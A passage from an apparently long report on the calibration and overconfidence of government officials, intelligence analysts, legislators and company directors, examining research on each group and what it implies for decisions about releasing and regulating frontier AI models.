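On an AI safety committee, this bias could make members too optimistic when they are asked how likely a safeguard is to hold, and too pessimistic when they are asked how likely it is to fail. A five-point bias is small compared with the officials' general overconfidence. But the staff who write the committee's papers choose which question members see, and at many companies they work for the people who want to release the model.

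### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. Before the survey, 689 officials chosen at random read a text saying that earlier participants had been overconfident. It showed a calibration curve and explained that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Reading it took two minutes on average. Another 643 officials answered the questions without reading the text.

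The officials who read the warning had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The difference is about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual scores and is very unlikely to be due to chance. That is a good improvement for a two-minute warning, but it closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the officials' scores and 0.25, the score they would have got by answering 50% to every question.

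Almost all of the improvement came from more cautious answers. Answers averaged 28 points away from 50% without the warning and 23 points away with it, which is like saying 73% instead of 78%. The officials learned nothing from the warning about which statements were true. We don't know how long the effect lasted, because each official took only one survey. Friedman also points out that people in the middle of a course may be unusually willing to take advice.

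Lowering everyone's confidence helps only if everyone is overconfident. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three- to four-hour commercial course. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger and said how sure they were. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. These ranges had been far too narrow, so the course made them much better. But on the true-or-false questions, the analysts had been underconfident from the start, and the course made them more underconfident. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training lowered confidence without giving the analysts better insight into what they knew.

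Mandel and Tetlock raised a similar objection in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). They worry that indiscriminate warnings against overconfidence will mainly produce underconfidence, which makes assessments less useful to the people who act on them. A safety committee that took Friedman's advice without testing itself could discount good evidence that a model is dangerous, along with weak evidence that it is safe.

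### The Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts that fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit made as part of their jobs. The forecasts appeared between 2005 and 2011 in reports on the Middle East and Africa for senior officials. A typical one was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war in the next six months. Barnes directed the unit and had given its standard phrases numerical values, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but the officials saw only the words.

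Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94% pointed the right way, and the Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes break this score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error
0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a person would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened. Resolution is the improvement that comes from distinguishing events that happen from those that don't, and calibration error is the penalty for stating probabilities that are too high or too low. The analysts did well mostly because of their excellent resolution. Their small calibration error came mainly from underconfidence, which averaged nearly 8 points. Mandel and Barnes could remove almost two-thirds of the typical gap by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%. Friedman advises his officials to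 do the opposite and treat something they think likely as closer to 60% than to 90%.

Barnes was in effect grading his own division, but two experts from outside it decided which events had happened. They couldn't score about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague or the outcome too mixed. Other forecasts had no number, only words like "could" and "might". When Mandel and Barnes counted these cases as partial or fifty-fifty calls, the Brier score stayed below 0.10. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) reports underconfidence again in a larger set of 2,013 forecasts.

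Other intelligence agencies have not always been so cautious. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments for senior policymakers. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. In another study, of 99 forecasts, US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

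### What could explain the difference

The officials had at most about a minute per question, while the analysts had time to think. Friedman accepts that his surveys measure intuition rather than considered judgment. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later thinking and because officials often have to decide in a hurry. If he is right, an AI safety committee's judgments would be more like those of his officials the less time it had to decide. When OpenAI first announced that Astra might be Critical, it had only a few days of test results.

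The analysts may also have had easier questions. In *Judging political judgment*, a 2014 reply to the Canadian study, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers note that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that more than half received nearly perfect scores. They write that weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St. Louis, where it varies more. Mandel and Barnes's second study found no evidence that easy topics explained the results, but nobody knows how hard the analysts' questions would have been for Friedman's officials. Difficulty probably matters a lot, since Moore and Healy found that people overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident when judging which city was larger and overconfident when estimating city populations.

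If this explanation is right, a safety committee could be well calibrated on some questions and very poorly calibrated on others. Its members might judge reasonably well whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month, if they have seen many such tests. But they would probably be far too sure about whether a new kind of model will still be under control in three years.

Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability made the analysts cautious. An analyst has to defend a forecast to a manager and to skeptical readers, whereas Friedman's officials took an anonymous survey. Consistent with this, the Canadian analysts were most underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers. They were also more underconfident about hard forecasts than easy ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. But accountability can't be the whole explanation. Kelly and Mandel expected their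 analysts to become overconfident once nobody was holding them responsible for their answers. This didn't happen on the true-or-false questions, perhaps because caution had become a habit.

If accountability does work this way, committee members who had to record their own estimates would be more careful than members who only voted. Which errors they guarded against would depend on who might blame them. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an intelligence agency usually suffers more for missing a disaster than for raising a false alarm, and that agencies under attack often learn only to avoid their last mistake. A director who hears mostly from investors may fear a needless delay more than a harmful release, so accountability to them could make her too ready to believe that a model is safe.

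Other experts and officials also usually reviewed drafts of the Canadian forecasts before publication, and each analyst's manager had the final say. Friedman thinks this kind of process may restrain individual overconfidence and sometimes overcorrect it. An AI committee would benefit similarly if independent specialists challenged its estimates before it decided. Discussion among the members alone might not help much, because people who already agree can become more extreme by talking to each other.

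Feedback is a less convincing explanation, even though it seems to work well for weather forecasters. Friedman's officials had received almost none, and every class he visited told him the idea was new. But the Canadian analysts didn't have systematic feedback on their accuracy either. Most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Feedback also doesn't always help. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with 69 trainee doctors, those who received feedback were no better calibrated than those who didn't. An AI committee should still track its accuracy, since otherwise it can't know which way it errs, but tracking alone may not make its members much better calibrated.

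The analysts were also forecasting events in which they had no part, an advantage that an AI committee may lack. People who run clinical trials know their subject well but want their own trials to succeed. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) compared such people's forecasts with what happened. On average they gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, and 13% did. Their Brier score for that question was 0.52, more than twice as bad as always saying 50%. If a safety committee takes its probabilities from the team that built the model, expertise and careful thought may not protect it from errors this large.

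## What legislators know, and how sure they are

Friedman asked his officials factual questions and how sure they were of each answer. Researchers have rarely, if ever, tested legislators this way. Some studies have measured what legislators know and others have measured how confident they are, usually about different subjects. Meanwhile, legislators are making more and more decisions about AI. In 2025, US state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills, and 38 states enacted roughly 100 laws (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*).

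### Knowledge of bills, facts and voters

The most direct evidence on whether legislators understand what their bills will do comes from *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), by the political scientists Adam Zelizer, Elizabeth Dorssom and Patricia Kirkland. They asked legislators and a large sample of the public how various proposals would affect government finances. They also gave participants expert research on the proposals, to see how much they learned and whether their opinions reflected the likely consequences.

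Legislators' beliefs about the fiscal effects were inaccurate and biased. The research made those beliefs more accurate, but legislators started out knowing about as little as the public, learned about as much, and showed no better reasoning skills.

It is less clear that better information changed legislators' opinions of the bills. After they received the research, their beliefs about the fiscal effects correlated more closely with their positions. They might have changed their positions to fit the evidence, or the evidence might have suited positions they already held. Lincoln University of Missouri's *Dr. Elizabeth Dorssom Co-Authors Study on Lawmakers' Understanding of Public Policy Impacts* (2025) is closer to the second explanation, since it describes legislators' assessments moving into line with their existing positions. If that is right, the research gave legislators better reasons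 for their views but did little to change them.

Zelizer, Dorssom and Kirkland measured accuracy and not confidence, so their results don't show overconfidence of any kind.

Officials do better on some other subjects. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the beliefs of American government officials and the public about disputed facts, such as how common voter fraud is and whether genetically modified food is safe. The officials were consistently more accurate, though not always by much. On health care spending they averaged 0.42, on a scale where 1 was the most accurate answer, against 0.34 for the public. Yet Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about the facts as much as ordinary partisans did. Officials hear about these disputes for years, which may be why they know more about them than about the cost of a new bill. A bill on frontier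 AI is probably more like the unfamiliar fiscal proposals.

Studies have consistently found that politicians' quick estimates of public opinion are no better than those of ordinary citizens, according to The Loop's *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters*. Public opinion is arguably the subject politicians have most reason to know, because their jobs depend on it. *Inaccurate politicians* (Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, 2023), one study of this kind, asked 866 politicians in four countries to estimate what percentage of the public supported various policies. Politicians also tend to assume that more voters agree with them than really do.

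Political experience doesn't seem to improve judgment in general either. Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* compared Dutch local politicians and university students on the same set of problems. In one, participants read about a woman who sounds like a feminist, then judged how likely it was that she works in a bank, and how likely that she works in a bank and is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but both groups often thought it was. The students made the mistake slightly more often, but the difference was only marginally significant. The paper also describes an experiment in which Dutch members of parliament were less prone than students to give very small probabilities too much weight. That would help someone judging an unlikely disaster, provided that she had a good estimate of its probability.

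### Confidence about winning elections

Politicians' confidence about their own careers is easier to check, because an election eventually shows whether they were right. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, interviewed 139 members of the national parliaments of Belgium, Canada and Israel. The MPs' average confidence that they would win re-election was about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sheffer and Loewen also used the previous election's results to calculate how safe each seat was, and this "electoral safety" averaged about 0.5. They counted the difference as overconfidence. In Moore and Healy's terms it is overestimation, because the MPs were judging their own prospects, not their rank among colleagues.

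The MPs also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had about a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save nobody. MPs who were more overconfident about re-election were more likely to choose the gamble. According to Sheffer and Loewen's online appendix (2019), each extra 0.1 of overconfidence raised the odds of choosing it by about a quarter. MPs with objectively safer seats were no more likely to do so.

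This is weak evidence that overconfidence makes politicians reckless. Both programs save about 200 people on average, so choosing the gamble shows a preference for risk, not a mistake. The link between overconfidence and choosing the gamble was no longer statistically significant when Sheffer and Loewen replaced their measure of electoral safety with whether each MP won the next election (p = 0.18).

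The MPs may not have been very overconfident. Putting average values into the appendix's model of re-election gives roughly a 70% chance of winning, close to the MPs' own estimate of 74%. The calculation is rough, and it leaves out ten MPs who didn't run again, some of whom may have expected to lose. But it suggests that much of the apparent overconfidence came from comparing the MPs' estimates with an index of seat safety that understated their chances of winning.

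The wording of the disease problem mattered far more than the MPs' confidence. 37% of MPs gambled when the text described the outcomes as lives saved, and 79% did when it described the same outcomes as deaths. Some MPs also read that they sat on the health committee that would vote on the programs, which was meant to make them feel accountable. They gambled about as often as the others (53% against 56%). Telling people they are on a committee evidently doesn't make them cautious by itself, though real accountability might have had more effect.

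*Electoral Overoptimism among Political Elites* (2025) measures misplaced optimism better, because it uses the probabilities that Swedish local politicians gave of their party winning government office. They were substantially overoptimistic, especially those in opposition or in leading positions. Leaders were more overoptimistic than other politicians only when their party had recently gained in the polls, which suggests that they gave good news too much weight. This is also overestimation, but of a party's prospects, and some of it is probably loyalty or wishful thinking.

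The Swedish leaders resemble the high-status Washington lobbyists, who were the most likely to overrate their success. If leading legislators are also too optimistic about laws they have sponsored, they may be slow to notice that an AI law isn't working. But optimism could also help because, according to the Swedish study, politicians who feel sure of winning have less reason to chase votes with short-sighted policies.

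### What expertise does to self-doubt

In *The Expertise Curse*, Pereira and Öhberg found some evidence that politicians are less careful on the subjects they know best, which suggests that ignorance is not the main source of overconfidence. The evidence comes from two experiments with Swedish politicians, about nine in ten of whom served in local or regional government.

In the first experiment, 1,669 politicians said which subject they knew most about and which they knew least about, out of healthcare, education, immigration, social welfare and housing. They also gave their opinions on a current proposal in each. Later they read about an imaginary group of voters who wanted them to take a position on one of the proposals, and who always disagreed with them. Politicians were randomly assigned a proposal from either their best subject or their worst, so any difference in response between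 the two groups should come from expertise, not disagreement.

Politicians rated several statements about the voters from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). On their best subject, politicians gave lower ratings than on their worst to the statements that the voters understood how complex the issue was (by 0.28 points) and that the voters had based their opinion on facts (by 0.35 points). Ratings were low even on the worst subject, averaging about 2.8 for both statements. Politicians were also slightly less likely to believe that the voters spoke for the majority on the politicians' best subject, but this difference disappeared when Pereira and Öhberg allowed for differences between the five subjects.

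The effects were more consistent among politicians with a college degree. Long experience in office made no clear difference.

In the second experiment, Pereira and Öhberg tried to make politicians feel more expert. They asked some of the 1,143 participants to describe a time when their expertise had helped to solve a problem, and others to describe how they first became interested in politics. Those who recalled their expertise agreed slightly less with the statement "I often have doubts about my own decisions in office", but the difference of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale could easily have been chance (p = 0.08). They were no more likely to say that paying attention to certain ideas was a waste of time. The experiment didn't test whether feeling expert makes politicians dismiss voters.

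Pereira and Öhberg measured how sure the politicians were but not who was right, so neither experiment shows that anybody was overconfident. A politician who has worked on hospitals for twenty years may have good reason to think that a group of voters has missed something. Of the kinds of overconfidence, the experiments come closest to measuring overprecision. They still give reason to worry about legislators who become their party's specialist on AI, because the rest of the party may be relying on the member least inclined to doubt her own judgment. In a 2010 survey that Pereira and Öhberg cite, 53% of Swedish members of parliament said they had a very good chance of influencing their party's position within their own area of expertise, compared with 9% outside it.

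### What surveys about AI have asked

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested what legislators know about AI and compared it with how sure they are. Self-ratings would be a poor substitute, because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that people's ratings of their own AI literacy don't match their results on objective tests. Existing surveys mostly ask for opinions, with a question or two about how informed respondents feel.

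For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Only 129 offices in 44 states answered, about 2%, and staff could answer for the legislator. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

Respondents reported how much they had heard about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a lot", but were not asked factual questions that would have shown how much they understood. When asked about regulation, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The other answer was that it was too soon to regulate because "we don't know enough about it yet".

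The 65% doesn't measure confidence, because the question had no "unsure" option, and legislators who were certain could give the same answer as those who were almost indifferent. A legislator might also want to regulate quickly because she knows little about a technology and fears what it could do. Answers to some other questions followed party lines. For example, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, and different knowledge of the software is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

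Local officials were more openly unsure. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in surveys from 2022 and 2023, most officials felt inadequately informed about AI. This finding is now mostly of historical interest, because officials have had three more years to read about AI and use it. It also doesn't necessarily apply to state or federal legislators, who have more staff and different duties.

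Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes the most recent of these surveys, a small, anonymous poll from March 2026 that 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered. Most used AI in their work, and most thought it made them more efficient. But 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork. On who should regulate AI, 73% of Democrats chose the federal government, while 40% of Republicans chose the states and 28% the federal government. About a fifth of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans were undecided. The percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans answering. If so, a single Democrat's answer would change the party's figure by almost seven points.

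Many Ohio legislators said they were "undecided" about AI policy, which is encouraging, but Axios reports no question about what they knew. A legislator can be unsure who should regulate AI and still be far too sure that current models are harmless, or that AI will be able to replace most office workers within two years. Feeling poorly informed in general doesn't prevent this overconfidence. Friedman's officials were used to working with incomplete information and were still badly overconfident.

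### Can good advice make up for it?

One argument against worrying about what individual legislators know is that they have staff, committee hearings, lobbyists and government agencies to tell them what a bill would do. Very few of them could personally check the safety of an AI model, but the same is true of a drug or a bridge. On this view, researchers should instead test the advice legislators get.

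Zelizer, Dorssom and Kirkland provide the best evidence for this. Legislators started with poor beliefs about the fiscal effects of bills but appeared to vote based on accurate ones. The researchers credit the legislative process, since the legislators had no special expertise or talent for learning. Many members may have followed party leaders who knew the costs, but that would support the same conclusion, because a legislature can vote on good information even if most of its members never learn it.

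Other studies show how information spreads among legislators. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer discusses experiments in which briefings made state legislators more likely to co-sponsor a bill and also influenced the colleagues who shared their offices. The podcast also describes research by the political scientist Christian Fong, who found that when members of Congress join a new committee partway through a term, their usual allies start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Members seem to notice who has become better informed and follow that person's lead.

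Following the few allies who specialize in AI is an efficient way to use scarce expertise, but it also lets those specialists' errors spread. If a legislature has three members who understand AI, their calibration matters far more than the average member's. Pereira and Öhberg's results give some reason to fear that the specialists will be too sure of themselves, and allies who follow them have no independent way to tell.

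Legislators are also selective about the advice they accept. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer found that briefings persuaded members who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to. The information helped some legislators take a position but also pushed the two sides further apart. *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (2019) concludes more pessimistically that studies have uniformly found that policy analysis reports have little independent effect on how Congress behaves. Legislators may still have accurate beliefs when they vote, because they could learn the facts from a report without changing their vote.

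Legislators may also take advice from people with a financial interest in the outcome. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate algorithms that estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that these tools were free from bias. After arguments about whether bias was a real problem and whether anyone could provide such proof, the legislature dropped the requirement and unanimously passed a law that opened the tools to public inspection. Jacobson and colleagues report that a computer science professor who testified played a key role in the debate, as did the director of the American Bail Coalition, who helped draft and amend the bill. The coalition's members insure bail bonds and lose business when courts release people without bail.

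The hearings seem to have worked reasonably well, since legislators learned that the first version of the bill required something difficult and replaced it with something practical. But the hearings depended on a lobby that happened to want transparency for a competitor's product. Two years later, when Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in insurance pricing, no academics testified. With frontier AI, most of the people who understand a model in detail work for the company that built it.

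Some legislatures also have very little staff. South Dakota's has roughly 60 people to help its members with research and drafting, the fewest in the country, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). One of its representatives, a farmland appraiser who serves up to 40 days a year, relies increasingly on AI to manage the work. A chatbot may well give him a better summary of a technical bill than an overworked researcher could. If the bill is about AI, though, his advice would come from a product of the industry he is regulating.

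Hurrying makes this worse. Kansas officials routinely prepare an estimate for legislators of what a bill will cost, called a fiscal note. But News From The States reports that committee chairs have increasingly held hearings immediately after a bill is introduced, before the note is ready. Officials then send a standard letter saying they expect the bill to have a fiscal effect and will provide details later. Even finished notes are often inaccurate. State auditors checked the notes for ten bills passed in 2018 and 2019 and found seven were off by more than 20%.

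Kansas could at least find this out because a fiscal note contains a number that auditors can later compare with what the state spent. Advice on AI bills seldom includes a number like this. When a witness says that a testing requirement will prevent serious accidents or drive companies out of the state, legislators would need to ask for a probability and a date before anyone could check whether they were right to believe the claim.

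## Company directors who rate their own knowledge of AI

Several organizations have asked company directors how well they understand AI, a question legislators rarely have to answer. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026 for its *Split Decisions* (2026). All worked for companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, about three-quarters of which were private.

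Seventy-five percent of the directors rated their understanding of AI as equal to or better than their peers'. But according to BCG's *The CEO's Guide to Closing the AI-Knowledge Gap with Your Board* (2026), 37% of the chief executives said boards lacked an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy, and 61% said boards were rushing to adopt AI.

The 75% figure doesn't show that directors are overconfident. BCG also claims that the directors who are least sure of their knowledge are more likely to want to speed up, which would make urgency and overconfidence separate problems. There is hardly any published evidence for that claim.

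### Why 75% is not too many

Of the BCG directors, 30% said they were ahead of most peers, 45% said they were "on pace" with them, 23% said they were behind some peers but learning, and 2% were uncertain. They claimed less than a group of drivers in which 75% say they are better than most drivers, where some must be wrong.

All of these ratings could be accurate. If BCG had tested the directors, the 30% who said they were ahead could have had the top 30% of scores, with the "on pace" group in the middle and the others at the bottom. Up to half of any group can truthfully say they are ahead of most of it, so the share who said they were ahead would prove overplacement only if it were more than half.

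Many individual directors may still have ranked themselves too high. The totals would look the same if some of the 30% were among the least knowledgeable and modest experts called themselves average. It is also unclear whether the directors were comparing themselves with colleagues on the same board or with directors everywhere.

The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* reported that three-quarters of board members rate their knowledge as adequate, but BCG didn't ask them that. A director who knows almost nothing about AI can truthfully say that she knows as much as colleagues who also know almost nothing. BCG's result is therefore compatible with a survey by McKinsey, another consultancy, in which 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, according to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026).

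Directors in Latin America and the Caribbean also rated themselves modestly. In a survey described on the blog of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), 263 directors rated their readiness to oversee technology and AI well below their boards' general effectiveness. Those with AI training were only a little more confident. Nobody tested what the directors knew, so even those who gave themselves low ratings may have overrated themselves.

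Moore and Healy's work suggests that most people will rank themselves below others on a very hard task, but only 23% of the BCG directors did. The directors may have been thinking of everyday business uses of AI, which feel much easier to understand than the safety of a frontier model.

### The chief executives' complaints

Chief executives see their boards at work, but they also have reasons to resent them. A board can dismiss a chief executive and usually sets her goals. The chief executives told BCG that an average of 35% of their performance evaluation depended on meeting targets for returns on AI, while directors put the figure at 27%. An executive under this pressure might well prefer a more patient board. As The Next Web points out, the survey can't show who is right about the pace, because some of the chief executives may be moving too slowly.

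The survey's wording could have inflated the chief executives' complaints. BCG asked them whether they agreed that "My board is rushing AI transformation". Friedman found that officials have a bias toward believing statements, and such a bias might account for a few points of the 61% who agreed, but hardly for all of it. Only 35% of the chief executives agreed with another statement, that their boards overestimate what AI can replace. A chart caption on BCG's web page gives this figure as 63%, but the text of the report and the later guide both support 35%.

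Executives rated their boards more favorably in a survey by the Conference Board, a business research organization. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 23% of 130 executives called their boards highly fluent in AI and 51% called them moderately fluent.

BCG also sells advice on AI to chief executives, so it benefits if they believe that their boards need help. Its guide recommends that chief executives personally teach their directors about AI. The Next Web objects that a board taught by its chief executive will find it harder to judge her AI strategy independently. At a company that develops frontier models, the chief executive might also be the person who most wants to release the next model.

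Most companies of the kind BCG surveyed use AI but do not build it. If their boards rush, they will probably waste money and plan job cuts badly. A frontier developer's board may have to decide whether to stop a release that could harm people outside the company, and its members could feel differently about speed.

### Do less confident directors want more speed?

BCG writes that directors who are less confident in their AI knowledge are more likely to think their companies are moving too slowly, and attributes this to fear of missing out. Its evidence is a chart of the directors who were uncertain of their knowledge. Of these, 40% said their company was moving too slowly and that this concerned them, 40% said the pace was inconsistent, and 20% said it was right.

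But only 2% of the 274 directors, five or six people, had described themselves as uncertain. The percentages in the chart exactly fit a group of five. If there were five, the 40% who wanted more speed were two directors.

Two out of five is compatible with almost any true rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Suppose that only 20% of all directors thought their companies were too slow, regardless of how much they knew. The chance that at least two of five would say so is

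1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.26

BCG may have also counted the 23% who were "behind some peers" as uncertain, which would make the group much larger. Even then, the claim needs a comparison with confident directors, and BCG published no figure for them. Morrison (2026), in *Survey Highlights Growing Disconnect Between CEOs & Boards on AI*, reported the 40% figure to corporate governance professionals without mentioning how few people it might represent.

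BCG also reports, again without giving numbers, that frustration with the pace was greatest among directors with a more permissive view of governance. This suggests a simpler explanation, that some directors want fewer restrictions.

The idea still deserves a proper test because, if true, it would change what to do about a hasty board. A director who doesn't know what AI can do may keep reading that competitors are using it to transform their businesses. If she can't tell which stories are exaggerated, she may push for speed in case they are true. Friedman's two-minute warning against overconfidence might only make her more anxious. She would benefit more from reliable information about what competitors have achieved. Chief executives may have the same fear. One director in the survey asked them not to get "pressured into the perception that you're falling behind".

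Another director might push just as hard because she is certain that AI can replace half the staff. The two would vote the same way, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask each of them separately how sure she was about the technology and how far ahead she thought competitors were.

### How many directors are AI experts

A board could worry less about its members' self-ratings if some of them were real experts. Counts of these experts differ enormously.

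The Conference Board used disclosures by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) found far more experts in the same index, using data from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on corporate governance. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers a wider range of US companies. *Enhancing AI Governance*, an MSCI Institute report by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, covers large and medium-sized companies in developed countries.

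| Source | Companies and date | AI expertise found |
|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | 2.7% of directors, up from 1.5% in 2021 |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500, June 2026 | About 20% of non-executive directors; at least one at 68% of companies |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | At least one director at 16% of companies |
| Tufford and colleagues | 1,120 companies in developed countries, June 2025 | 2% of directors; at least one at about 25% of companies |

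One count of AI expertise on S&P 500 boards is about seven times the other, probably because the two define an expert differently. Real growth can't explain the gap. Tufford and colleagues looked in directors' biographies for professional or academic experience directly relevant to AI. Morgan Stanley counted directors whom ISS identifies as having "AI skills", and 62% of them had joined their boards by 2022, before most companies began adopting generative AI. Some of these directors are doubtless real experts, but ISS seems to apply the label generously.

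### Should a board appoint an expert?

Boards sometimes add experts after a disaster. Boeing agreed to appoint a director with expertise in airplane safety when it settled a shareholder lawsuit against its directors over the fatal 737 Max crashes. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) describes the appeal of such appointments. An expert can ask better questions and notice evasive answers. Overconfident managers tend not to seek outside advice that might prove them wrong, but they can't easily avoid an expert who sits on the board.

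The best evidence for this view comes from cybersecurity. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 38 people, including directors with and without expertise, security chiefs and consultants. They write in *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that non-experts often asked questions such as "How are we doing?" or took questions from published lists. Experts could keep asking follow-up questions. Some boards relied on security chiefs to explain how the board should oversee them.

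The non-experts thought their oversight was adequate. They believed general business experience was enough if they also followed best practices, and some were confident they would notice if a security chief was hiding something. Their confidence may have been misplaced. Lowry and colleagues asked another 33 security chiefs what percentage of their peers leave things out of board reports to flatter themselves or their bosses, and the median estimate was 40%.

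This is closer to showing overestimation than anything in the BCG survey, because it compares directors' opinions of their own work with what better-informed people think of it. But experts have an interest in saying that expertise matters, and interviews can't show whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer breaches.

The main argument against appointing an AI expert to a board is the effect on the other directors. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, warn that the other directors may defer too much to the expert, challenge management less and have less reason to learn about AI. Another concern is that many AI experts own shares in AI companies or do business with them. Even so, Gesser and colleagues would not discourage a company that has found a good candidate.

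Shapira and Nili call the tendency to overvalue the views of people with more authority "authority bias". They mention Enron, the energy company that collapsed after a huge accounting fraud. A management professor they cite suggested that its board missed the fraud partly because several directors were financially sophisticated and the rest deferred to them.

John Almandoz and András Tilcsik followed 1,307 American community banks between 1996 and 2012 and summarized their results in *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016). Overall, the share of directors who were banking experts had no clear relationship with a bank's survival. Among banks facing great uncertainty, however, those with a higher share of bankers on the board were more likely to fail. Almandoz and Tilcsik suspect that the causes were overconfidence, rigid habits of thought and too little disagreement. One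 chief executive they interviewed said that bankers on a board pursue riskier loans because they trust their own experience.

The sources of uncertainty included rapid growth and intense competition, both of which are common among frontier AI companies. The result is a reason not to fill their boards with AI specialists, but only a weak reason not to appoint a first one, because most of the banks already had at least two bankers among about ten directors.

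An expert also needs some influence. By June 2025, only 14% of the boards that Tufford and colleagues studied had what they call an integrated AI expert. Such a director is independent of management, has enough time and a financial stake in the company's long-term success, and holds a meaningful role, such as a committee seat. Experts most often lacked a meaningful role. The financial stake is a debatable requirement for a frontier developer, because a director who profits from a release may be less willing to stop it.

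### How confidence spreads between colleagues

Deference changes whose judgment a board follows. In six studies, reported in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and others found that colleagues can also change how highly people rate their own judgment.

In the first, 104 students guessed strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how their accuracy ranked against other students'. Cheng and colleagues then randomly paired them to work on similar photographs for 15 minutes, and afterward asked them to estimate their rank on the solo task again. How much partners overestimated their rank was not significantly correlated before they worked together (−0.12). Afterward the correlation was 0.32, so students with an overconfident partner tended to become more overconfident about work they had already finished.

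The second study tested the cause more directly. In it, 425 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs and ranked their own performance. Some of them first saw two answers from an invented partner who had performed at about the 25th percentile, along with her true results. On average, participants ranked themselves 15 points too high if this partner had ranked herself near the 90th percentile, and 11 points too low if she had correctly ranked herself near the 27th. People who saw no partner ranked themselves only 2 points too low. The overconfident partner influenced participants even though they had a chance to win money for accurate rankings and could see that she was wrong.

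Confidence also spread to people who had never seen the boastful partner. In a third study, 255 new people saw answers from participants in the second. They ranked themselves about 9 points higher, relative to their performance, if the participant whose answers they saw had earlier seen her.

People didn't seem to notice this influence. In a fourth study, participants rated overconfident partners as less competent and said these partners had influenced them least, but the participants' own confidence rose just as it did after seeing a confident, skilled partner. Later studies found that the effect could last for days and carry over to an unrelated task. It occurred only when the confident person belonged to the participant's own group.

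Directors of the same company probably see each other as one group, and they work together for years. A confident chair might therefore make the whole board more confident, including members who think the chair is wrong. Outside critics might have much less effect on the board's confidence.

The participants in these studies were students and online workers ranking themselves at trivial tasks, so the studies don't show that directors would become too sure that a model is safe. A 1993 experiment by Paese and Kinnaly is closer to that situation. Participants saw a peer's answers to a knowledge test and how certain the peer was of each. When the peer was confident but usually wrong, participants became more overconfident when they retook the test. Cheng and colleagues consider this result ambiguous because participants had copied many of the peer's answers, and so may have felt sure of the peer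 rather than of themselves. A director who defers to the board's AI expert would similarly be relying on someone else's answers.

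## Experts, forecasters and the public on AI progress and risk

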